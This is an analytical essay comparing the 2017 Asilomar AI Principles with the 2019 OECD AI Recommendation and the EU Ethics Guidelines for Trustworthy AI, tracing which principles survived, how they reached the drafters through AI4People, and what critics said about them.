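# Which Asilomar AI Principles survived into the OECD AI Principles and the EU guidelines for trustworthy AI

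## The three documents and a test for whether a principle survived

The Asilomar AI Principles are twenty-three short statements about how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on them in January 2017. Two official texts followed in the spring of 2019. An expert group wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI at the request of the European Commission, and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, through which mostly wealthy democracies coordinate policy) issued its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. Most of principles 1 to 18, which cover research practice and the ethics of AI systems in general, have a counterpart in both official texts. Principles 19 to 23, which cover very capable future systems, are almost entirely missing from both.

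How much that finding is worth depends on what counts as a counterpart, and on what sort of documents these are.

### Who wrote each text, and with what force

Anyone may sign the Asilomar principles. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, coordinated the drafting and published the result online as an open letter. The signature counter on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) stands at 5,720 (an older tally further down gives 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others). The letter is addressed to nobody in particular, and someone who signs it and then ignores the principles risks only embarrassment. Legislators have occasionally endorsed the list. The State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) supports all twenty-three principles as guiding values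 for AI development and policy, but it is a resolution, a statement of the legislature's opinion, and it came four years after the two official texts.

The EU guidelines were written by an expert group and are not EU policy. The Commission set up the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018 and asked it to draft them. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments through an open consultation, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In a disclaimer on the draft, the group took sole responsibility for the contents and warned readers not to treat them as an official position of the Commission, although Commission staff had helped prepare the draft.

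The Commission kept some of that distance when the final version came out. In a policy paper of the same day, the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it called the guidelines non-binding, noted that they create no new legal obligations, and welcomed them as "valuable input for its policy-making". That is a way of receiving a document without adopting it. On one part, though, the Commission went further. The core of the guidelines is a list of seven requirements:

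- people's freedom to make their own choices, and their oversight of the system
- technical soundness, including safety
- protection of privacy and proper management of data
- openness about how a system works and what it can do
- fair treatment of different groups of people
- the good of society and of the environment
- responsibility for results, with audits and redress

The Commission wrote that it "supports" these seven, and encouraged developers, suppliers and users of AI to apply them. It then restated each one in its own paragraph. The Commission therefore backed the seven headings but not the much longer text the experts wrote under them, at least not sentence by sentence. Anyone tracing a phrase has to know which of the two documents it comes from.

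The third text, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is the only one that governments agreed. Forty-two countries adopted it on 22 May 2019, by the count in the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019); the centre, at Harvard, had two people on the group that advised the OECD. The first half contains five principles for "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active part in the life of an AI system, including those who only deploy or operate it:

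- benefits for people and the planet, with growth that more people share in
- respect for human rights, democratic values and fairness
- enough information for people to understand an outcome and challenge it
- systems that are robust, secure and safe
- responsibility of AI actors for the proper working of their systems

The second half contains five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and the labour market.

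A Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD says that in practice it carries "great moral force" because it represents the political will of the countries behind it. Other members expect each adherent to do its utmost to carry it out, and a member that does not intend to usually abstains from the vote. The Council also told one of its committees to monitor what adherents do and to report within five years, an arrangement the Asilomar letter lacked.

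Adherents to the OECD AI Principles, who now number 47, updated the text in May 2024. A comparison meant to show what the OECD adopted from Asilomar therefore has to start from the 2019 wording, written two years after Asilomar, rather than the version now on the OECD's website.

### Four terms from the long-term principles

The Future of Life Institute groups the last five principles under the heading "Longer-term Issues", and these principles contain terms that the rest of the list does not.

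Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. None of the twenty-three principles uses the term, but principle 19 is relevant to it. In that principle, the signatories decline to make strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do, because there is no consensus.

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Under principle 23, people should develop it only to serve ethical ideals that are widely shared, and everyone should benefit from it, not just a single state or organisation.

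In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better version of itself, which then builds a better version still. This is one proposed route from AGI to superintelligence, and possibly a fast one. Principle 22 would require strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve themselves this way or to copy themselves.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Principle 21 names "catastrophic or existential risks" together, but a catastrophe may kill a great many people and still leave survivors who recover. A policy text can therefore contain a good deal about serious harm and nothing about existential risk.

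### Four grades and three questions

Comparing the actions each document recommends is a better test of whether a principle survived than counting how often Asilomar's words appear in the official texts. Word counts can mislead. For example, the phrase "long-term" occurs twice in the body of the 2019 OECD text, once about public investment in research and once about building up expertise, and neither passage concerns the subject of Asilomar principles 19 to 23. Comparing recommended actions gives one of four results for each principle.

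- Kept: the later text contains the same demand.
- Narrowed: the same demand is there, with a smaller scope or weaker force.
- Recast: the theme is there, but the demand is a different one.
- Absent: there is no such clause.

An Asilomar principle's grade depends on whether the later clause requires the same thing, of the same kind of system or actor, and with the same force. If it meets all three conditions, the principle is kept. If the later clause requires the same thing but covers fewer systems or people, uses a weaker verb, or allows more exceptions, the principle is narrowed. If the two share a subject but require different things, the principle is recast. Additions do not lower a grade, so a principle is still kept if the later clause contains everything in it and adds further duties.

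The question about actors can affect whether a principle counts as having survived. Under Asilomar 5, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The OECD text also has a clause on cooperation, but it applies to governments, which are to cooperate in advancing the OECD's principles and sharing knowledge. A laboratory that raced its rivals and skimped on testing would violate the first clause but not obviously the second. Because the change of actor changes what anybody has to do, this can be a recasting at most.

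A principle's force could mean the standing of the whole document or the strength of the wording in a given clause, which depends on whether it says "must" or "should" and on any qualifications that follow. The test counts only the wording. If standing counted, every Asilomar principle that reached the OECD text would come out stronger simply because governments had agreed to it, and the test would no longer measure anything. The strongest verb, "must", occurs in three of the twenty-three Asilomar principles: 13, on personal data and liberty, and 21 and 22, which are both among the long-term principles.

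Whether a principle was narrowed or recast will sometimes be a matter of judgement, and reasonable readers could grade a principle one step higher or lower. They should find it harder to justify changing a grade from kept to absent.

### One clause worked through

Asilomar 6, "Safety", is a good test case because every text on AI ethics covers safety, and the versions look very similar at first. Its OECD counterpart, principle 1.4, has three parts. Part (a) matches the Asilomar sentence almost phrase by phrase, and parts (b) and (c) add duties.

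| Element | Asilomar 6 (2017) | OECD 1.4 (2019) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "AI systems" | "AI systems" | Match |
| Quality demanded | "safe and secure" | "robust, secure and safe" | Match; "robust" added |
| Period | "throughout their operational lifetime" | "throughout their entire lifecycle" | Match, with a longer period |
| Conditions | None | "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" | Added |
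| Threshold | None | No "unreasonable safety risk" | Added |
| Proof | "verifiably so where applicable and feasible" | None | Lost |
| Supporting duties | None | Traceability; risk management in every phase | Added |

The OECD clause covers a somewhat longer period. An operational lifetime begins when somebody starts using the system. The lifecycle, as the OECD defines it, begins earlier, with design, data collection and model building, then runs through "verification and validation" and deployment to operation and monitoring.

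The OECD AI Principles, however, set a threshold for safety that is weaker in wording. The Asilomar AI Principles call for systems to be safe without qualification, and qualify only the demand for proof. The OECD principles qualify safety itself, accepting a system that functions appropriately and poses no *unreasonable* risk. In practice the two thresholds may be much the same, because no engineer reads "safe" as "free of all risk".

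The OECD text loses the verifiability requirement in Asilomar 6, which demands both that a system be safe and that someone be able to show it. Only the first demand has a counterpart. The OECD lifecycle definition includes "verification and validation", and part (c) says AI actors should manage risk in each phase, but listing verification as a stage of development creates no duty to reach any particular result at that stage. An operator could carry out the usual checks, fail to establish that the system is safe, document the remaining risk as reasonable, and still comply.

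Under part (b), on traceability, AI actors should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that people can analyse a system's outcomes and respond to inquiries. This is closer to a different principle, Asilomar 7, under which it should be possible to find out why a system caused harm. A principle's counterpart may well sit under another heading, and one OECD clause can correspond to two Asilomar principles. Similarly, the word "robust" is new to the safety clause, but Asilomar 2, on research funding, already contains a question about making AI "highly robust" against malfunction and hacking.

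Asilomar 6 is graded "narrowed" because only part of what it asks for survived, applied to the same systems with somewhat weaker force. Someone who regards verifiability as an implementation detail could defensibly grade it "kept", but that seems to understate the loss. Declaring a complicated system safe is far easier than demonstrating that it is, and the demonstration is the part of Asilomar 6 that would take a developer real work.

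### Why similar wording does not prove borrowing

Even if the clause had been graded "kept", with identical wording, the OECD's drafters would not necessarily have taken it from Asilomar. A clause can appear in both texts by descent, where the later drafters took it from Asilomar directly or through an intermediate document. It can also appear by convergence, where both groups reached it from other sources. The grades don't distinguish the two, because a principle can be kept through convergence or recast by drafters working directly from the Asilomar text.

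Similarity between two documents is evidence of borrowing only to the extent that it would be surprising without borrowing. "AI systems should be safe and secure" is unsurprising, because any committee asked for principles on a new technology would write something like it. The OECD's additions about foreseeable use and misuse are ordinary language in product-safety law. AI policy and ethics were also being discussed before Asilomar. The OECD dates its own policy work on AI to a forum it held in 2016, and the European Commission credits Japan's G7 presidency that year with putting AI ethics high on the international agenda.

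Four kinds of evidence would be stronger. The clearest is a citation, and the OECD Recommendation does not cite Asilomar. Its preamble lists the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and earlier OECD instruments on privacy, cryptography and digital security, then mentions work on AI in "other international governmental and non-governmental fora". That phrase would cover Asilomar and dozens of other initiatives. On the EU side, the European Commission says the guidelines build "in particular" on the work of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Fundamental Rights Agency. This does not rule out Asilomar's influence, since either body may have drawn on the Asilomar text.

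A drafting record can show how a clause moved from one text to another. *Scoping the OECD AI principles* is one such record, covering the deliberations of the OECD's advisory group, AIGO. The OECD confirms that this work informed the draft Recommendation.

Shared drafters are the next kind of evidence. The OECD's list of AIGO members includes two European Commission officials, Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger, who link the two official texts. It also includes Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind, and people at both laboratories very likely knew the Asilomar list. But knowing a text only gives a member the opportunity to pass it on, and in a group of over fifty experts, someone was bound to know almost any relevant text.

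The last kind of evidence is an unusual phrase that appears in both documents and that two committees would not have chosen separately. In Asilomar 6 the obvious candidate is "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", which the OECD clause lacks. For this one principle, the wording gives no reason to prefer descent over convergence. The European Commission did use the word "verifiably" in its own paragraph on technical robustness, which said that AI systems should be "verifiably safe at every step". That is suggestive, but it is a single adverb, verification is a standard idea in safety engineering, and the sentence is from the Commission's paper, not the experts' guidelines. Drawing much from it would require a second coincidence of the same sort or a document that connects the two.

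A clause may be missing because the drafters rejected it or because nobody raised it, and the finished text looks the same either way. For the OECD Recommendation, only the drafting records could settle the question. For the EU guidelines, the December 2018 draft provides some evidence, since it included a passage on long-term risk that the experts cut back before April 2019.

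## How the twenty-three Asilomar principles were chosen and what they ask

The Future of Life Institute based its first list of principles on existing reports about the opportunities and threats of AI. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers reviewed these reports, wrote out a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed it by looking for overlaps. They then surveyed the people coming to the conference, collected suggestions for improvements and extra principles, and revised the list heavily before the meeting opened.

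The list changed again at the conference, on 5 to 8 January 2017. Small groups discussed the principles and wrote detailed comments, which led to several new principles, improved versions of old ones and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then asked all the attendees how strongly they supported each version. Rehbein (2018), in *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, quotes the Institute's original wording of the rule for keeping a principle: "we only retained principles if at least 90% of the attendees agreed on them".

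That wording suggests that some principles failed, but the Institute's account of the process doesn't list them or identify the earlier reports. The conference programme does show slight rewording. Three of the four research questions in principle 2 closely resemble session titles that Conn (2017) published for the Institute in *Beneficial AI 2017*. One title includes the question of how to make AI systems do what people want "without crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked", and principle 2 has the same question but omits "crashing". Another is about updating "legal systems, international treaties and algorithms", whereas principle 2 mentions only legal systems and adds the management of AI's risks. The programme doesn't show which version came first.

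In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended and signed, called the list "something like a meta-analysis" of existing proposals. He mentioned that Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had already published principles. He was explaining why he had signed, so this is weak evidence about which earlier reports the organisers read.

Still, the influence of a list made this way is hard to trace. If the list condenses views that were already common in 2016, a later text may resemble it because both drew on the same reports. The 90% rule makes this worse, since a sentence that nine in ten experts will accept is seldom distinctive. The long-term principles are the main exception, because few committees would independently write a clause on recursive self-improvement.

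### Who attended and who signed

About 155 people attended, judging by the names Conn listed with the group photograph. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director was there, put the number at 150. Two critical papers give figures several times higher: "almost 1000" in Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues' *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and over 1,000 in Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). Both figures probably count signatories rather than attendees. The number of attendees matters because, under the 90% rule, sixteen objectors among 155 voters were enough to block a principle.

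The attendees included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun of Facebook. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both written about the dangers of superintelligence for years, also attended, as did the economist Jeffrey Sachs, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Jack Clark and Verity Harding were there too, so they already knew the list when they later served on the OECD's advisory group, AIGO.

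Three of the seven members of the organising committee worked for Microsoft, Google or IBM. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Institute, helped pay for the event and spoke on its panel about superintelligence. One of the event's two and a half days covered human-level AI and what might come after it. Earlier that week, a panel at a workshop for the Institute's grant recipients had debated whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

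More than 1,000 AI researchers and almost 2,000 other people signed the list within the first six weeks, according to Bartosch and colleagues. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* gives later totals of 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, so just under a third of the signatories were researchers. It names Stephen Hawking and the Dutch politician Kees Verhoeven among them. People signed the list as a whole, some with reservations about particular principles, so the total doesn't measure support for any single principle.

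### Principles 1 to 18

The five research principles are mostly about the people who build or fund AI. Principle 1 is that research should aim for beneficial rather than "undirected" intelligence. Principle 2 is that investment in AI should come with funding for research on keeping its use beneficial, in law, economics and ethics as well as computer science. Principle 3 is that researchers and policymakers should have a "constructive and healthy exchange", and principle 4 is that researchers and developers should have a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency. Principle 5 is that rival teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards.

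The ethics group is much longer, and most of the later comparisons draw on it.

| No. | Name | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Safety | Systems are safe and secure for as long as they operate, and verifiably so where feasible |
| 7 | Failure transparency | People can find out why a system caused harm |
| 8 | Judicial transparency | An autonomous system with a part in a court's decision provides an explanation that a competent human authority can audit |
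| 9 | Responsibility | Designers and builders of advanced systems have a responsibility to shape the moral consequences of their use and misuse |
| 10 | Value alignment | Designers of highly autonomous systems can assure that the systems' goals and behaviour match human values |
| 11 | Human values | Systems are compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| 12 | Personal privacy | People have a right to see, manage and control the data they generate |
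| 13 | Liberty and privacy | Use of AI on personal data does not unreasonably curtail people's liberty, real or perceived |
| 14 | Shared benefit | AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible |
| 15 | Shared prosperity | The wealth that AI creates reaches all of humanity |
| 16 | Human control | People decide whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, in pursuit of goals that people chose |
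| 17 | Non-subversion | Those who control highly advanced AI respect and improve the civic processes that a healthy society needs |
| 18 | AI arms race | Nobody enters an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |

Some of these principles are narrower than their names suggest. Principles 9, 10 and 17 apply only to "advanced", "highly autonomous" and "highly advanced" systems respectively, and the list defines none of these terms. Bartosch and colleagues object that principle 9, read literally, excuses the makers of simpler systems. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM who sat on the organising committee, wanted principle 10 to cover systems that work closely with a human who makes the final decision. Principle 12 covers data that people generate but not data that others collect or infer about them, which Bartosch and colleagues consider by far the larger part. Principle 18 is aimed at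 an arms race in autonomous weapons, so a country could build such weapons outside an arms race without breaching it.

Nineteen of the twenty-three principles use the verb "should". Principle 9 uses neither "should" nor "must" and describes designers and builders as "stakeholders". The other three use "must", but two of them qualify it. Principle 13 includes the word "unreasonably", so some loss of liberty is acceptable, and principle 21 requires only an effort, which can fail. Principle 22 has the firmest wording on the list, since certain systems must be under "strict safety and control measures" with no exception for what is feasible or reasonable. A text that omits only the long-term group, which includes principles 21 and 22, therefore loses most of the force of the original wording as well as the long-term subject matter.

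### The long-term principles are five different kinds of clause

Under Principle 19, people should not plan on the assumption that AI will stop improving at some particular level. The principle doesn't predict AGI or require anyone to do anything to an AI system. Drafters of an official text could agree with it and still leave it out, because such texts normally set out what people should do rather than what they should believe.

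Principle 20 states that advanced AI "could" profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and calls for care and resources to match. Governments might reject it because they doubt the claim, or because they accept the claim but don't want to commit the money.

Principle 21, a rule for managing risk, is the closest of the five to ordinary policy, because regulators in aviation and medicine already match precautions to dangers. A drafter could keep this method and delete only the words "catastrophic or existential", which would narrow the principle.

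Principle 22 is a control only on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could quickly increase their quality or numbers. Someone writing technology-neutral principles might drop it as too specific, whatever they thought of the danger. In 2019 they could also have objected that no such system existed.

Principle 23 limits what superintelligence may be developed for and who should benefit from it, so a perfectly safe system that served only one country would violate it. A government that regards AI as a source of national advantage therefore has a reason to dislike the principle, whether or not superintelligence is plausible.

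The five could be missing from an official text for very different reasons, so their absence alone doesn't show that its drafters thought long-term risk was far-fetched.

### What "commensurate with their expected impact" means

Under principle 21, efforts to plan for and reduce a risk should be proportional to its "expected impact". In decision theory, expected impact is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

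| Invented risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hospital software | 1 in 2 | 10 | 5 |
| AI kills everyone | 1 in 1 million | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| AI kills everyone | 1 in 100 million | 8 billion | 80 |
| AI kills everyone | 1 in 10 billion | 8 billion | 0.8 |

The hospital failure is likely but small. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected impact 1,600 times greater, so under the principle it would receive far more effort. The principle is worded this way so that planners don't ignore extinction just because it probably won't happen.

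In the last two rows, extinction has a far larger expected impact than the hospital failure if its probability is one in a million, but a smaller one if its probability is one in ten billion. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those probabilities for something unprecedented. Lin raised this problem in his interview with Conn, using the probability in the third row. He worried that very large harms "break the formula" however remote they are, and he asked whether "commensurate" refers to the probability, the damage or their product. "Expected impact" suggests the product, though a reader unfamiliar with the mathematics could take "expected" to mean "anticipated".

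The principle ties effort to the size of a risk without accounting for how much good the effort would do, so a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce would require more work than a smaller one with a cheap remedy. This could be defended as a reason to fund research into the larger risk, but most public bodies don't set budgets that way.

### Criticism in 2017 and 2018

The most common complaint was vagueness. Rohde (2018) reviewed the list in *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and found that few of the principles make clear who has to carry them out. She observed that what counts as a "healthy" exchange under principle 3 depends on who is taking part. She also saw nothing in principle 5 that would guide a team whose commercial interests conflicted with it. Lin raised a similar concern about "beneficial" in principle 1, because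 most policies benefit some people at the expense of others. He thought that principles 1 and 14 implicitly rely on consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its results are best overall, which might permit serious harm to a few people for the sake of many. Principle 11, on dignity and rights, partly answers that objection, but the list gives no order of priority for principles that conflict.

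Rohde also defended the list, arguing that one can read it like legislation, which sets high ideals and leaves room to interpret them case by case. This is only half convincing, because courts interpret legislation and nobody has that role for the Asilomar principles. Bartosch and colleagues, writing for the Federation of German Scientists, pressed this point by asking who has the right to define the list's many undefined terms.

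They also objected to who had chosen the principles, since everyone on the programme committee had a direct or indirect professional interest in AI. Rehbein, one of their co-authors, warned in his own article of a Silicon Valley avant-garde deciding how everyone else will live. Lin, by contrast, praised the rare mix of technologists, economists, ethicists and civil-liberties lawyers. Both seem right. The range of professions was wide for an AI conference in 2017, but the Institute chose the guests, and hardly any of them were accountable to voters.

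Blue and Hogan later traced the problem to the event's model, a 1975 meeting at the same site where about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA research. Critics have long argued that this meeting left the public to accept what experts had decided. Its recommendations gained some force when the US National Institutes of Health made them conditions for research funding in 1976, but no funder backed the AI list.

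Rehbein's sharpest argument was against the 90% rule. Because a restriction needed 90% support, a minority of just over 10% could block a ban on autonomous weapons, and he thought this explained why principle 18 is only about an arms race. Under the EU's precautionary principle, authorities act against a possible serious harm before they have proof of it, so he would have expected 90% support to be needed to *allow* the technology. The rule did favour whatever was already permitted, but the Institute never published the rejected versions, so the record doesn't show whether a ban came to a vote. An open letter also can't grant or withhold permission. The organisers were themselves critical of autonomous weapons, and Bartosch and colleagues acknowledge that the Institute presented a film about their dangers during UN negotiations in November 2017.

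The critics disagreed about very capable future systems. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the list, accepted principle 19 as it stands, since scientists should avoid unjustified assumptions about anything. But he was bothered by an implied message that superhuman AI was close, which he thought distracted people from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse existing methods. Roman Yampolskiy, another signatory, defended the principle by comparison with cryptography, where researchers routinely plan for the worst case. If they prepare for maximally capable AI and turn out to be wrong, he argued, they will still be in great shape. His argument is a better reply to the charge of bad science than to Weld's concern that preparing would take attention away from other problems.

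Bartosch and colleagues, by contrast, expected AGI to arrive eventually and found the long-term principles much too weak. They objected that even failed efforts could satisfy principle 21, that principle 22 would let work on self-improving systems continue under controls, and that principle 23 rests on the assumption that people should be allowed to build a superintelligence. They wanted red lines that were agreed in advance and enforced. Their criticism of principle 19 seems to misread a warning against assuming technical limits as a refusal to set legal ones. Someone who expects no technical limit has more reason to want a legal one. Their objection to principle 23 looks stronger in hindsight, since the Future of Life Institute itself called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence in 2025.

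## How the Asilomar text reached the official drafters in 2018

The Asilomar principles reached the EU's drafters mainly through a November 2018 document in which a group of academics merged six lists of AI principles, including Asilomar's, into five principles. A month later the EU expert group adopted those five in its draft guidelines and cited all six lists in a footnote, which is the clearest kind of evidence for borrowing. But most of the clauses found only in Asilomar's list were lost in the process.

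### How AI4People merged six lists into five principles

The academics were working for AI4People, a project that began in February 2018 to advise on AI policy in Europe. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, chaired its scientific committee. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, thought another new list would be redundant, because so many organisations had already published one, and decided to combine existing lists. They chose six:

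- the Asilomar AI Principles
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, then still a draft
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE
- the nine principles of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission
- five principles proposed by a committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and non-profits

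The number of principles each list contributed is a better guide to its weight than the order of the lists, which is roughly chronological and puts Asilomar first. In a footnote, Floridi and his co-authors explain that they left out Asilomar's five research principles because they thought these concerned the practicalities of developing AI in universities and companies. They also used only three of the Partnership's eight tenets. That left 47 principles, of which 18, or 38%, came from Asilomar.

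Those 18 included all five long-term principles. The remaining principles, 1 to 5, could not reach the drafters this way. They include the rule that rival teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

Next, the academics compared the 47 principles with the four that medical ethicists commonly use: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. These four covered most of the material, but had no obvious place for the demand that people be able to understand an AI system's decisions and hold someone responsible for them. The academics added a fifth principle, "explicability", to cover that demand.

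The table follows the Asilomar principles that are recognisable in their comparison, and shows what the EU draft then had under the same heading.

| Asilomar principle | Treatment in the AI4People paper | EU draft, same heading |
|---|---|---|
| 23, common good | Beneficence: the name stays, the limit on superintelligence goes | AI should improve individual and collective wellbeing |
| 12 and 13, personal data | Non-maleficence: people's access to their data and control over its use | AI should protect privacy and liberty |
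| 18, arms race | Non-maleficence: one of several threats | Nothing |
| 19, capability caution | Non-maleficence: a need for "caution" | Nothing |
| 22, recursive self-improvement | Non-maleficence: one of several threats | Nothing |
| 16, human control | Autonomy: quoted almost in full | Rights to choose whether to be subject to AI decisions, to opt out and to withdraw |
| 14 and 15, shared benefit and prosperity | Justice: both cited by name | Even distribution of good and bad effects |
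| 7 and 8, transparency | Explicability: a general demand for transparency | Systems that people can audit and understand |

The comparison doesn't individually mention the other seven Asilomar principles in the pool (6, 9, 10, 11, 17, 20 and 21). Floridi and colleagues still claim that their five principles "capture the meaning of each of the 47", which seems true only in a very general sense. Principle 21, for example, ties the effort spent on a risk to its expected impact. "Do no harm" includes no such rule, so someone could fully accept it and still make no effort to prevent improbable catastrophes.

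Principle 22, which calls for strict safety and control measures on recursively self-improving AI, lost more of its content than any other. The AI4People paper lists recursive self-improvement alongside an arms race as a threat that Asilomar "cites", but omits the safety and control measures. A few lines later, it concludes that the point is to prevent harm, whether from people's intentions or from a machine's unpredicted behaviour. None of its twenty policy recommendations concerns AGI, superintelligence or self-improving systems.

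Principle 19, "Capability Caution", became harder to understand. The original principle cautions against *assuming* that AI will stop improving at some level. The paper makes the idea look important by putting its name in the heading of the section on non-maleficence. But it refers to the need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities", which a reader could easily take as advice about the limits themselves.

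The change to principle 23 is easier to miss because its title, "Common Good", survived. The Asilomar principle restricts the purposes for which anyone may develop superintelligence. The House of Lords used the same phrase for a general hope that AI will benefit humanity. Floridi and colleagues treated the two as versions of one principle and quoted only the House of Lords, so they kept the hope about AI in general and dropped the restriction on superintelligence.

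Merging sometimes strengthened a principle. Under Asilomar 16, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI. AI4People kept this and added that people should be able to take a decision back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. It also broadened transparency. Asilomar 7 and 8 apply when a system has caused harm or played a part in a court's decision, whereas AI4People's principle of explicability applies to AI generally.

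According to the paper, two of the six lists, Asilomar's and the Partnership's, also share a sentence, which states that AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". The Partnership dates from September 2016, so Asilomar may have borrowed the sentence from it. The overlap means that the six lists are not all independent evidence of what AI ethics requires. The paper places the Partnership's version under beneficence and Asilomar's under justice, which suggests that the sorting was loose.

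### What the expert group did with the five principles

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) credits AI4People with having "proposed and justified" the five principles, and cites its paper in four footnotes. Asilomar appears in a fifth footnote, which lists the documents that AI4People had surveyed. That footnote is good evidence that Asilomar influenced the draft through AI4People, but weak evidence that anyone consulted the original list while writing it. There is also slight evidence that no one did, because the draft mentions the European Group on Ethics' nine principles and "36 other" ones, which makes 45, two short of AI4People's total.

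They also wrote their own explanation of each principle. Under "do no harm", AI systems should protect people's dignity, integrity, liberty, privacy, safety and security, and should not threaten the democratic process or freedom of expression. Developers should avoid discrimination, manipulation and negative profiling when they collect and use data. The text also covers ideological polarisation, the needs of children, minorities and other vulnerable groups, and harm to animals and the environment. It does not address capability caution, an arms race or recursive self-improvement, the three Asilomar items that AI4People had placed under the same heading.

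Two of the three appear elsewhere in the draft. The experts warn of an "uncontrollable arms race" in a passage on lethal autonomous weapons, where they side with a European Parliament resolution of September 2018. Self-improving AGI appears in a disputed passage on longer-term concerns. Neither passage cites Asilomar or AI4People, so the subjects evidently came from other sources. Autonomous weapons were already under negotiation at the UN, and some members of the expert group had a long-standing interest in AGI.

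The five principles would probably have come out the same if AI4People had never read the Asilomar list. Four of the five headings come from medical ethics. Floridi and colleagues found the idea of beneficial AI, usually at the top, and some demand for understanding and accountability in all six documents. Privacy was a principle in five of them and autonomy in four. Floridi and colleagues attributed the arms race, self-improvement and capability caution specifically to Asilomar, and the experts left all three out of "do no harm". The route from Asilomar through AI4People is well documented, but only the part of Asilomar that other lists shared was passed on.

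The borrowing from AI4People itself is easier to prove, because the guidelines use its unusual term "explicability". According to a footnote in the draft, the literature normally uses "explainability", and AI4People introduced "explicability" to cover both understanding and accountability. The final guidelines kept the term. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, lists their four principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which is AI4People's list with beneficence removed and two names changed. Two committees are unlikely to have chosen "explicability" independently. Asilomar used "transparency", however, so the word can be traced back only to AI4People.

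### The European Group on Ethics as a rival source

Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the expert group for the Commission, names a statement on AI by the European Group on Ethics as the experts' first theoretical input. The European Group adopted the statement in March 2018, and one of its representatives presented it at the experts' first meeting that June. The experts kept building on it afterwards. Smuha mentions Asilomar only in a footnote, as one of several non-governmental efforts, alongside AI4People, the Montreal Declaration and the Partnership on AI.

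The European Group on Ethics set out nine principles in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018):

- human dignity, including limits on misleading people into thinking a machine is a person
- autonomy, so that people can set their own standards and live by them
- responsibility, with AI serving social and environmental goods that people have chosen democratically
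- justice, equity and solidarity, including equal access to AI's benefits and action against biased data
- democracy, with public debate on the main decisions about AI
- rule of law and accountability, including redress and clear liability
- security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity, with strict testing before release
- data protection and privacy
- sustainability, for the sake of the planet and future generations

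The draft EU guidelines base their principles on the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU's institutions, whereas Asilomar's principles rest on the agreement of nine in ten people at a conference. An expert group working for the Commission had an obvious reason to prefer the legal foundation, and it explained in the draft how to reason from rights. For example, the right to dignity leads to the principle that people may make their own choices, which leads to a requirement for informed consent.

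The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence described fundamental rights as the "bedrock" for formulating ethical principles. This fits awkwardly with its adoption of AI4People's five principles, which came from medical ethics and a survey of other people's documents. The experts seem to have used fundamental rights to justify a list whose headings they took from AI4People.

The two sources were not independent. The European Group on Ethics' nine principles were among the 47 that AI4People merged, so they reached the expert group twice. In its statement, the Group calls the Asilomar list "one of the leading initiatives" and notes that its signatories were mostly scientists, AI researchers and people from industry. A page later, the Group warns against letting particular disciplines or industry actors dominate the debate, a warning that fits Asilomar but doesn't name it.

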